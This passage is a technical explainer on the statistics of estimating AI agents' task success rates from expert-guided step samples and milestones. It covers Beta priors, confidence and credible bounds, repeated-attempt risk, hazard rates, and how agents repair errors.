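Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers, shows why a Beta(a, b) prior is convenient. If c of N messages are useful, the probability of that count is proportional to sᶜ(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᶜ. Multiplying this by the prior density adds the exponents, so the posterior (updated) distribution is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + c and b + N − c. The prior's a and b therefore act like successes and failures that the evaluator imagined before seeing any messages.

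With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate is equally likely. Three useful messages out of ten then give Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 33%. The forum post that proposed the Expert Completion Ratio instead sets a and b to 1/50, which gives Beta(3.02, 7.02) and a mean of 30.1%. This prior barely moves the estimate from the observed 30% but still allows a slight chance of failure at a step where all ten messages were useful. With a = b = 0, the mean would be exactly c/N, the simplified version that Højmark and colleagues use to explain milestones, and ten useful messages out of ten would imply certain success.

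### Multiplying the steps

If the uncertainties at different steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means. With the 1/50 prior, the four-step run gives

9.02/10.04 × 3.02/10.04 × 10.02/10.04 × 6.02/10.04 = 0.162.

The average of s² under a Beta distribution is a(a + 1)/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)]. Multiplying these averages for the four steps gives 0.0339. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.162², leaves a variance of 0.0078, so the standard deviation is 0.088.

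The full distribution of a product of Beta variables has a complicated formula, but Botts gives a simple way to simulate it:

1. Draw one value at random from each step's posterior.
2. Multiply the values.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the products. The 9,750th is the 97.5% upper limit.

For the four-step run, the limit is about 37%. The matching lower limit is about 3%, so the central 95% interval runs from 3% to 37%. An evaluator without software can approximate the upper limit with a lognormal distribution, which has the shape of a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the rate. Matching its mean and standard deviation to those above gives σ² = ln(1 + 0.088²/0.162²) = 0.26, and the limit is

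0.162 × exp(−σ²/2 + 1.96σ) ≈ 0.39.

A uniform prior at each step lowers the mean to 14.9% and the limit to about 32%. With the 1/50 prior, tripling the number of messages at the same step rates would lower the limit to about 28%.

Botts also shows how to include the results of full runs. Suppose the agent has failed 20 full runs of the same task. For each simulated product, the evaluator simulates 20 full runs with that success rate and keeps the product only if all 20 fail. About a tenth of the products remain, with a mean of about 7% and a 97.5% limit of about 18%. It is better to compare the two kinds of evidence before merging them, because the merged figure hides any disagreement.

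### How small priors add up

The choice of prior makes little difference in the four-step run, but it can decide the result when there are many steps or when a count is zero. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) lists three popular priors that are supposed to be uninformative, and argues that none of them really is. They are the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) and the Haldane prior (a = b = 0), to which the 1/50 prior is very close. The table compares their effects, with 1/50 in place of the Haldane prior:

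| Prior at each step | Estimate for the four-step run | Estimate for thirty steps with 10 of 10 at each | 97.5% limit for one step with 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14.9% | 7% | 28% |
| Jeffreys | 15.5% | 25% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 16.2% | 94% | 2% |

In the thirty-step column, the expert has judged 300 messages and found every one useful. With a uniform prior, the estimated task success rate is still only (11/12)³⁰, or 7%, because the prior adds an imaginary failure at every step. The 97.5% upper limit is 16%. An evaluator who chose this prior out of caution would therefore conclude that the agent usually fails, despite its perfect record.

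The effect is already large with eight steps. For double_then_double, a uniform prior would have lowered the Expert Completion Ratio from 98.4% to 50%, although the agent solved the task in 96% of full runs.

Independent uniform priors on each step's success rate imply that a long task will almost certainly fail, even though each prior looks neutral on its own. Each has a mean of 1/2, so over thirty steps the mean task success rate is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion, before the expert has read anything.

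The step priors can be chosen so that the task success rate has a uniform prior. With K steps, the first gets the prior Beta(1, 1/K), the second Beta(1 + 1/K, 1/K), the third Beta(1 + 2/K, 1/K), and so on. This works because a Beta(a, b) variable multiplied by an independent Beta(a + b, c) variable has the distribution Beta(a, b + c). If all ten messages are useful at each of thirty steps, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%, as if the agent had completed the task ten times out of ten. But this prior adds at least one imaginary success to every step and hardly any failures. If only five of the ten messages were useful at each step, it would raise the estimate to about 34 times (1/2)³⁰.

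The safest remedy is to collect more data. If all 100 messages are useful at each of thirty steps, the uniform prior gives 74% and the 1/50 prior gives 99%. If that would take too much of the expert's time, the evaluator can at least publish the results under both priors.

### When no message at a step is useful

The last column of the table shows the opposite danger. If none of ten messages is useful, the 1/50 prior gives Beta(0.02, 10.02), and the 97.5% upper limit for the step rate is 2%. For the uniform prior, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the limit as 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1)) after n failures, which is 28% for ten. The exact binomial limit, which uses no prior, is the step rate at which ten failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance. It is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 31%.

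Suppose 5% of the agent's messages at this step are useful. Ten samples will all be useless 60% of the time, and the 1/50 prior will then give an upper limit of 2%, which is too low. An evaluator who relied on this "97.5%" limit would be wrong most of the time, and every error would make a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

The reason is that a prior with tiny parameters is far from neutral. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* notes that as a and b shrink towards zero together, the Beta distribution approaches one with half its weight on a rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) studies priors of the form Beta(1/n, 1/n), which include this one at n = 50, and derives a second limit, the Haldane prior, from the resulting estimates. When a count contains both successes and failures, the 1/50 prior acts like the Haldane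 prior, and the estimate is almost exactly c/N. Before any message arrives, however, it is close to the two-point distribution, with 46% of its weight on rates below 1% and another 46% on rates above 99%. Ten failures rule out the rates above 99% and leave the evaluator nearly certain that the step is impossible.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no successes, and recommends building the prior from what the evaluator already knows. If earlier tests suggest a rate r, and the evaluator trusts them as much as m observations, Botts uses a Beta(a, b) prior with a = mr + 1 and b = m(1 − r) + 1. Suppose 20% of messages were useful at similar steps, and the evaluator trusts that rate as much as five observations. The prior is Beta(2, 5), and after ten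 failures the upper limit on the success rate is about 30%.

An expert-guided run also ends when none of the messages sampled at a step is useful, so the upper limit has to allow for the possibility that every later step is easy. For example, a run might have 9 useful messages out of 10 at the first step and none at the second. If the evaluator assumes every later step is certain to succeed, uniform priors on the success rates of the first two steps give an upper limit of about 24% for the whole task.

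### Credible and confidence bounds

The limits from posteriors are credible bounds, while the exact binomial limit is a confidence bound. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains the difference for intervals. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that rate is. A credible bound does not guarantee this coverage for every possible true rate, as the example with a 5% step shows.

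Credible bounds can still do well in repeated experiments if the prior is reasonable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 yes-or-no results and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Credible intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated level, as did the Wilson interval, an approximate confidence interval that *LLMs as MDP Designers* also uses. The test favoured the credible intervals because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution as the prior.

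Two common methods, the textbook interval and the bootstrap, did much worse. The textbook interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors, so it has zero width when all results are the same. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results and has the same problem, since resampling ten useful messages always gives ten useful messages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that with 15 yes-or-no results, bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. An evaluator who uses the Expert Completion Ratio should avoid both methods, because steps with ten useful messages out of ten are common.

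These tests cover single rates, and a confidence bound for a product of rates is harder to find. The simplest method divides the permitted error among the steps. For a 97.5% limit on a four-step task, each step's limit may be wrong 0.625% of the time. For counts of 9, 3, 10 and 6 out of 10, the exact upper limits are then 99.9%, 72.5%, 100% and 91.8%, and their product is 67%. This limit is guaranteed if the counts are independent, but it is nearly twice the credible limit of 37%.

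In 1957 the statistician Robert Buehler found a less conservative way to construct a confidence limit for the product of two rates. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) describes a general version for lower limits. The evaluator first chooses how to rank all possible results, for example by the product of the observed rates. They then find every combination of true rates under which the probability of a result ranked at least as high as the observed one exceeds the permitted error. The lowest product among these combinations is the lower confidence limit.

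In Li's example, a machine works only if both of its parts work. One part passed all 6 of its tests and the other passed all 8. If their true pass rates are r₁ and r₂, the probability of this result is r₁⁶ × r₂⁸, which is at most (r₁r₂)⁶. At a permitted error of 10%, the lower limit for the product r₁r₂ is therefore 0.1^(1/6), or 68%. Dividing the error equally between the two parts gives separate limits of 61% and 69%, whose product is only 42%.

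Evaluators need an upper limit for dangerous tasks, and they can get one by reversing the same construction. If three steps of a task always succeed and 44% of messages at the fourth are useful, the true success rate is 44%. With ten samples per step, there is a 2.7% chance that at most one message at the fourth step is useful, which makes the estimate 10% or less. So an upper limit that never falls as the estimate rises, and that is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, must be at least 44% when the estimate is 16.2%. If it were below 44% there, it would also be below 44% for estimates of 10% or less, and would be wrong at least 2.7% of the time. The credible limit of 37% is lower because it uses the four separate counts and relies on the prior, whereas this limit uses only their product.

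Buehler limits are hard to calculate for long tasks. Li's numerical examples have one or two components, and Li names the number of components as the main unsolved computational problem. One general method stores a number for every possible combination of counts. With ten samples per step, four steps have 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations, and twenty steps have about 7 × 10²⁰. The simulated credible bound remains the practical choice for long tasks, provided the evaluator checks how much it depends on the prior.

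### What the interval leaves out

All of these limits are calculated as if the counts were correct and the steps independent, and they cover only the random error from sampling the messages. The expert's labelling errors can shift an estimate by more than the width of its interval. Routes that the method ignores can do the same, as they did in the milestone experiment. Lin and colleagues prove that when steps are dependent, their probabilities can each be perfectly calibrated and still multiply to the wrong probability for the task.

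Differences between expert-guided runs are another omission. The calculation for one run describes only the route that the run took. Milletarì and Kundu analyse a similar problem in benchmarks, where tasks differ in difficulty and the agent attempts each one several times. Applied to guided runs, their result is that the average of M runs has variance

(τ² + σ²)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true product from route to route and σ² is the average variance from sampling the messages. Judging more messages at each step reduces only σ². To reduce the contribution of τ², the evaluator needs more runs.

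Three runs are too few to estimate τ² well. Suppose they give estimates of 8%, 16% and 24%. The average is 16%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With three values, the usual 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, or about 20 points, so it runs from below zero to 36%. It also relies on a bell-curve approximation that is doubtful for so few results. When estimates are this far apart, a narrow interval calculated from the pooled counts would be misleading.

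### Records with no successes

When all n full runs fail, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the success rate as 3/n. A hundred failed runs therefore give an upper limit of about 3%. For a 97.5% limit, the 3 becomes 3.7. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to the exact binomial limit and show that, of the common priors, only the uniform prior and one from the statistician Arnold Zellner agree with it.

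An expert-guided run stops at the first step without a useful message, so later stages are never attempted. A record of failures at every stage, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a clean sheet, therefore has to come from milestones with prepared starting points. They reanalyse the "Implement paper" record from Phuong and colleagues, which has ten failures at each of four milestones.

The calculation starts with every set of milestone rates that would produce forty failures with a probability of at least 2.5%. Among these sets, the product of the four rates is highest when the rates are equal. Setting (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.8%, so the upper bound on the task success rate is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. An evaluator using full runs would need about 61,000 failures to reach the same bound.

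Phuong and colleagues calculated a credible bound for the same record, using a uniform prior at each milestone, and reported a limit just below 1 in 2,700. Here the credible bound is higher than the confidence bound, the reverse of the four-step example. Both are valid, because the credible bound describes the posterior and the confidence bound reflects how often the procedure gives a false bound.

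### Risk over repeated attempts

A confidence bound on success in one pass through the task is of little use for an agent that can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how likely the agent is to finish within B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. That probability depends on how far a failure sets the agent back.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only by passing all k milestones in a row. The last of these passes can fall on any attempt from number k to number B, so there are B − k + 1 possible places for the winning streak. Each has a probability of at most p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where pᵢ is the rate at milestone i. The probability of finishing is therefore at most

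(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can be spread over any of the B attempts. The number of possible places is then the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, and the bound becomes

[B!/(k!(B − k)!)] × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

With four milestones and 100 attempts, there are 97 places in the first case and about 3.9 million in the second.

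For the case with ten failures and no successes at each milestone, the researchers calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. If each failure erases all progress, the first formula gives a limit of 169 attempts. That formula slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10, because at a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

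The gap widens quickly with more attempts. Based on the same forty failures, the upper limit on the risk after 100 attempts is 0.6% if failures erase progress and 98% if they don't, so the forty failures are reassuring only in the first case.

More testing also helps much less when progress is kept. The table shows how many attempts keep the risk below 1% for different numbers of failures at each of four milestones. The middle column uses the formula, so it shows 169 attempts for ten failures.

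| Failures at each milestone | Attempts allowed if a failure erases all progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of observed failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. If the agent has to pass all four milestones in a row, this cuts the risk per attempt by a factor of about 16, so it can make up to about 16 times as many attempts at the same overall risk, compared with only about twice as many if it keeps its progress. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need to see about 1,200 failures if the agent has to pass all four in a row, and 16 million if it keeps its progress.

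Many real tasks are closer to the second case. An agent that has written a working program or stolen a password usually still has it after the next command fails, but an attacker who is discovered and locked out may lose everything. In other tasks, the agent can save its progress only at certain points. If four milestones have one such point in the middle, the number of failures needed grows roughly with the square root of B. An evaluator should work out what a failed attempt erases before deciding how many tests to run.

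The bounds also hold only if the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal. This rule and the numbers in the table apply only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance and every test fails.

The untested transport assumption, which here has to hold after every possible history of attempts, is the hardest condition to defend. An agent would violate it by learning from its failed attempts, or by doing better when continuing from its own work than from the evaluator's.

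The upper limit is this low almost entirely because of the assumption. If the measured rates are right on average, but success at one milestone can depend in any way on success at the others, we know only that the agent can't complete the whole task more often than it passes any single milestone. The upper limit for one pass through the task then rises from 1 in 16,600 to 8.8%, the same limit that forty failed full runs would give.

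## When mistakes can be repaired and steps depend on each other

All the limits above describe a product of step rates. This product equals the task success rate only if rejected messages never lead to success and every useful message leaves the agent equally likely to succeed. The researchers who proposed the Expert Completion Ratio called both assumptions questionable and expected the first to become harder to assess as models got better at correcting their errors.

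### When a mistake costs only a turn

If a task has five required steps and 60% of the agent's messages at each step are useful, multiplying the five rates gives a success rate of 0.6⁵, or 0.078. This is correct if the first useless message ruins the attempt. If a useless message only uses up a turn, an agent with ten turns succeeds whenever at least five of its messages are useful. The probability of that is 0.83, more than ten times as high.

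The gap is much wider when useful messages are rare (own calculation):

| Useful share at each of five steps | Product | Success within 10 turns | Success within 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 15% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.16% | 18% |

In the last row, the product is 1 in 100,000, but with 30 turns the agent would finish more than one attempt in six.

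Most mistakes fall somewhere between fatal and free. Let s be the useful share at a step and r the probability that the agent repairs a mistake and gets back to where it was. If u is its chance of eventually passing the step, and it has plenty of turns, then

u = s + (1 − s) × r × u, so u = s/(1 − (1 − s)r).

With s = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the agent passes each step 75% of the time and completes all five 24% of the time.

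### When useful messages lead to different places

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can give the agent's overall success rate even when the steps depend on each other, provided each rate is measured given the steps before it and averaged over the situations the agent would reach on its own. The Expert Completion Ratio does not meet the second condition, because it measures later rates only in the situation the expert chose.

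Suppose half of the agent's messages at the first step are useful. Half of these useful messages lead to a branch where 80% of the next messages are useful, and the other half lead to a branch where only 20% are. The agent gets through both steps with probability

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25.

An expert who recognises the better branch will follow it and record rates of 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.40. In a task with five such pairs of steps, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.6⁵, or about 10. An expert who mistook the worse branch for the better one would get 0.10 for a single pair.

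Taking more samples can make this error larger. Suppose only 1 message in 100 leads to the better branch and 49 in 100 lead to the worse one, so the true success rate is 10.6%. With ten samples, the better branch seldom turns up, and the average estimate is 13%. With 100 samples, it turns up 63% of the time, and the average estimate is 29%. The interval around the estimate also gets narrower, even though the estimate is further from the true rate.

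Continuing from a random useful message, as in Rosenbluth sampling, would remove this bias, but more guided runs would go down poor branches and stall. The proposal was to continue from the best message instead, in the hope that the success rate on its branch would overestimate the rate on the others, which is the safer error for a dangerous task.

### Errors in opposite directions

Ignoring repair makes the estimate too low, and following the best branch makes it too high. The next table combines them in the two-step example. The expert follows the better branch and always gets 40%, while the true rate depends on how often the agent repairs a mistake (own calculation, with plenty of turns):

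| Chance of repairing a mistake | True success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 41% | 40% |
| 80% | 63% | 40% |

At a repair rate of 50%, the two errors almost cancel. The estimate is too high at lower repair rates and too low at higher ones. An evaluator who sees only the counts can't tell which row applies, so they can't safely use the estimate as an upper or lower bound. To decide between the rows, they need evidence about what agents do after a mistake.

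### What success on longer tasks can reveal

One possible source of evidence is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If every step has the same success rate and any mistake fails the task, the task's success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, never changes.

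Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard roughly fits data from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He measured a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life was 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% success rate at 0.32 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) of that length, or 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

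Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that often recovers can produce the same fit. In the five-step example, an agent that repairs half its mistakes passes each step 75% of the time, so its success also falls exponentially with length. A constant hazard shows that the chance of getting past each step stays the same, but not how many mistakes the agent made along the way.

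In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the hazard, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail the further they get. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of succeeding at a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)ᵏ) for constants c and k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

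The choice of curve matters most where success is rare. On a task ten times as long as the half-life, a constant hazard implies a success rate of 1 in 1,024, while a Weibull curve implies 6% with k = 0.6 and 20% with k = 0.37. The data can't settle the shape where success is nearly certain either. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable is twenty times longer on METR's curve than on the Weibull.

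### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A falling hazard sounds like evidence that agents recover from mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Imagine that an agent survives each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 10% of the time, and that half the tasks of every length are easy:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Average as a share of the row above |
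|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 89% |

The hazard is constant on each task, but the agent seems to have a 50% chance of failing in the first hour, 18% in the second and 11% in the third. These chances fall because the hard tasks drop out of the successes early, so the later figures describe the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

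Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the footnote's claim as a theorem. If tasks can differ in difficulty, an overall Weibull curve with shape k is compatible with any shape of k or higher within each task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had looked like evidence of a falling hazard.

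Running each task more than once can distinguish between these explanations. In the table, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 1% if it is hard, or 41% on average. That equals the average success rate on two-hour tasks, as expected when the hazard within each task is constant. The success rate on two-hour tasks would be lower than 41% if the hazard rose during a task, and higher if it fell.

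Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's repeated runs. Using only pairs of runs from separate batches, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older data release, and for three of the five the analysis could cover in the newer one. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release whose lengths came from timing people, the evidence for a rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

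The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and proves that final results alone usually can't test it. If the early steps of long tasks are harder, success drops faster with length, and the data look the same as they would if the hazard rose during each task. So METR's results can't establish whether an agent's mistakes on a particular task are fatal, and someone has to examine the runs themselves to find out.

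### How errors begin and persist

*Failure as a Process* does this for coding agents. Its dataset contains 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025, each used with three agent programs on 89 command-line tasks. Of these runs, 610 succeeded. In each of the 1,184 failures, annotators marked the decisive error (the one that in hindsight determined the outcome), the point after which the agent never correctly recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

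Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign appeared around step 16. The median repair window was one step, although 44% of decisive errors left at least three. These windows describe what the agents did, and a better agent might still have rescued some of the runs.

In one failure, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. It learned of the problem only at step 23, when another command reported that there was no repository. An expert judging step 2 before the command ran would probably have approved it. In 31% of the decisive errors, the agent similarly acted on something it had not checked. An expert can miss such errors as easily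 as the agent does, and the step rate is higher when that happens.

Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error, which is stronger evidence that rejected messages can still lead to success. Treating every error as fatal would leave only the other 29%, or about 177 runs, and lower the overall success rate from 34% to 10%. An expert might not reject every message that the annotators counted as an error, so this factor of 3.4 is only a rough guide to how much a product of step rates might underestimate the success rate.

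The median successful recovery lasted five steps, and the median failed attempt lasted twelve. If each mistake in the five-step example uses up five turns instead of one, a limit of ten turns leaves room for only one mistake, and the success rate falls from 83% to 23%. Error signals appeared in about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one signal while it could still recover in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

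### How often agents repair a serious mistake

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured repair directly in agents that operate a desktop computer. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 long tasks, found the root error in each and corrected any unrelated earlier slips. They then replayed each run up to the root error, or to a point 5 to 25 steps after it, and let the same model continue, which gave 2,250 starting points in total.

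Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task from 23.7% of its starting points, GPT 5.5 from 21.7% and Kimi-K3 from 12.0%. The three smaller open models stayed below 5%. Recovery became less likely with delay: Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time when it took over immediately after the error and 18% after 20 steps, and no model recovered after 25 steps. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, so by then the one showing the error was no longer visible.

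The kind of mistake mattered even more. Of the 48 unaided recoveries made immediately after an error, 33 followed execution slips such as wrong clicks or typos. These slips caused 118 of the 619 failures, so the agents repaired 28% of them, compared with 3% of other errors. They repaired no planning errors without help. A wrong click usually shows on the next screen, but a bad plan can look fine for a long time. The median error in the benchmark stayed hidden for 17 steps.

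The three strongest models together recovered from 18% of their starting points without hints, 24% when told that there was an error, and 37% when told where it was. Finding the mistake was therefore a large part of the problem, but the models usually failed to recover even when given its location.

An evaluator should not use 22% or 24% as the repair rate r in the formula. Hu and colleagues took their starting points only from failed runs, which leaves out every mistake the agent had already repaired. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes are of a kind it repairs 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind it repairs 10% of the time. Its overall repair rate is 50%. But nine in ten of its unrepaired mistakes are of the second kind, so a test that starts from unrepaired mistakes would measure a repair rate of only 18%. The benchmark shows that these agents rarely recover from some mistakes,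 and it probably understates how often they repair the rest.

### Errors that outlast the step

An unrepaired mistake can affect later steps through the agent's history and through the files and databases the agent has changed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of history with a simple task. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistake by turn 15. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 turns.

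To find out why, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect may be small in current reasoning models.

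In an expert-guided run, the agent always continues from a message the expert approved, so its history is unusually free of mistakes. If every mistake is fatal, this is the right condition for measuring later step rates, because a successful unaided run contains no mistakes either. If the agent can repair mistakes, it will work from a flawed history for part of many successful unaided runs. The step rates from the guided run may be too high for that part.

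Changes to files and databases affect reasoning models too. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze 319 runs after an agent had stored a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The two models got 50% of the next few values right. With a truthful note about the error, they got 66%. When the researchers instead edited the history to show the agent storing the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the models got 44%.

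In the unedited runs from which these states came, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, a wrong value was still in place, and the software had confirmed storing it. This suggests that anyone who restarts an agent partway through a task should restore the history and the environment to the same moment. If a rejected message has already run and changed a file, deleting the message from the transcript does not undo the change.

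### When the same step is harder in a longer task

Even without mistakes, a step can become harder because of what surrounds it. Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each number depended on the one before. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 of the long one.

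The difference appeared in every repetition. In one of them, among runs with no earlier mistakes, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the steps they shared was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains, and the longer lists explained about half of that drop.

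When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of the short version. Starting each milestone with a fresh prompt could likewise make later milestones look easier. The Expert Completion Ratio avoids this problem because every step is sampled within the full task, with the agent's earlier messages in context. Zhao's test used arithmetic exercises without tools, and nobody has run the same test on long agent tasks.

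### Allowing for repair in the estimate

A Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, can represent repair explicitly. An agent could move from "on track" to "in error" and back again before it ends in success or failure. With one pair of these states for each step, the chain gives the formula for u above. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe software that builds such chains from records of agent runs by grouping similar steps into states and counting the moves between them. The software also tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next move once the current state is known, in which case a simple chain is the wrong model.

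They checked the method on seven sets of controlled runs, and the predicted success rates at different lengths were within about 5 percentage points of those in held-out data. Rare successes would be harder to predict. The software adds one imaginary observation to every possible move, as a uniform prior would. In a chain with five intermediate states, if the agent left a state 93 times and never moved directly to success, the software would still give that move a 1% chance. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, that imaginary observation could determine the estimate.

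With a handful of expert-guided runs, it is simpler to have the expert sort the rejected messages by how easily the agent could undo them. Suppose that 60% of the messages at a step are useful, 20% are slips that the agent repairs 80% of the time, and 20% are wrong plans that it never repairs. The agent's chance of passing the step is then 0.6/(1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or 71%. The repair rates should be estimated from the same agent on similar tasks, ideally by letting it continue from a sample of rejected messages.

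Without such data, the evaluator can calculate the estimate for several repair rates. The next table does this for the four-step run from earlier sections, with step rates of 0.9, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6, and for a task with 20 steps at a rate of 0.7. It assumes that the agent has plenty of turns (own calculation):

| Chance of repairing a mistake | Four-step run | Twenty steps at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.08% |
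| 20% | 21% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 33% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 59% | 19% |

The 95% credible interval for the four-step run was 3% to 37%, so a repair rate of 80% would put the success rate well above it. For the twenty-step task, the success rate is about 240 times as high with 80% repair as with none, and sampling more actions at each step would not reduce that difference.

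## Checking the estimate with full runs and rare-event sampling

An evaluator can use some extra runs and labels to measure the repair rate and test the other assumptions behind the product of step rates. The table lists four checks in order of cost. Its figures are based on three guided runs of 20 steps with ten samples per step, a step rate of 0.7, a limit of 30 messages, and the earlier prices of $10 for a full run and $100 an hour for an expert who judges one message a minute (own calculation).

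| Check | Cost | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue from 40 rejected messages | $240 | Rejected messages can still lead to success |
| Have a second expert relabel one guided run | $330 | The labels depend on who gives them |
| Make 100 full runs and three guided runs of a five-step version | $580 | All errors combined |
| Make three more guided runs, continuing from random useful messages | $1,300 | The best message leads to an unusually easy route |

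### Results that should rule out an estimate

Continuing from rejected messages is more informative near the end of a hard task. Early on, the agent usually fails even after a useful message, so the evaluator learns little from the outcome. The three guided runs will contain about 45 rejected messages in their last five steps, where the agent has on average three steps left to pass. To continue from one of these messages, the evaluator restores the transcript and the environment, carries out the message and lets the agent use its remaining turns.

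If every mistake is fatal, none of the 40 continuations will succeed. By the formula in the previous section, eight successes would imply a repair rate of about 40% and a task success rate of about 1%, which is 13 times the product of the step rates. The evaluator should then recalculate the success rate with the measured repair rate instead of using the plain product. Even if all 40 fail, the repair rate could still be 18%, which would make the true success rate three times the product. Mistakes near the end may also be easier to notice than a bad plan at the start. The successful transcripts are worth reading, because if the agent carried on without undoing anything, the expert was probably wrong to reject the message.

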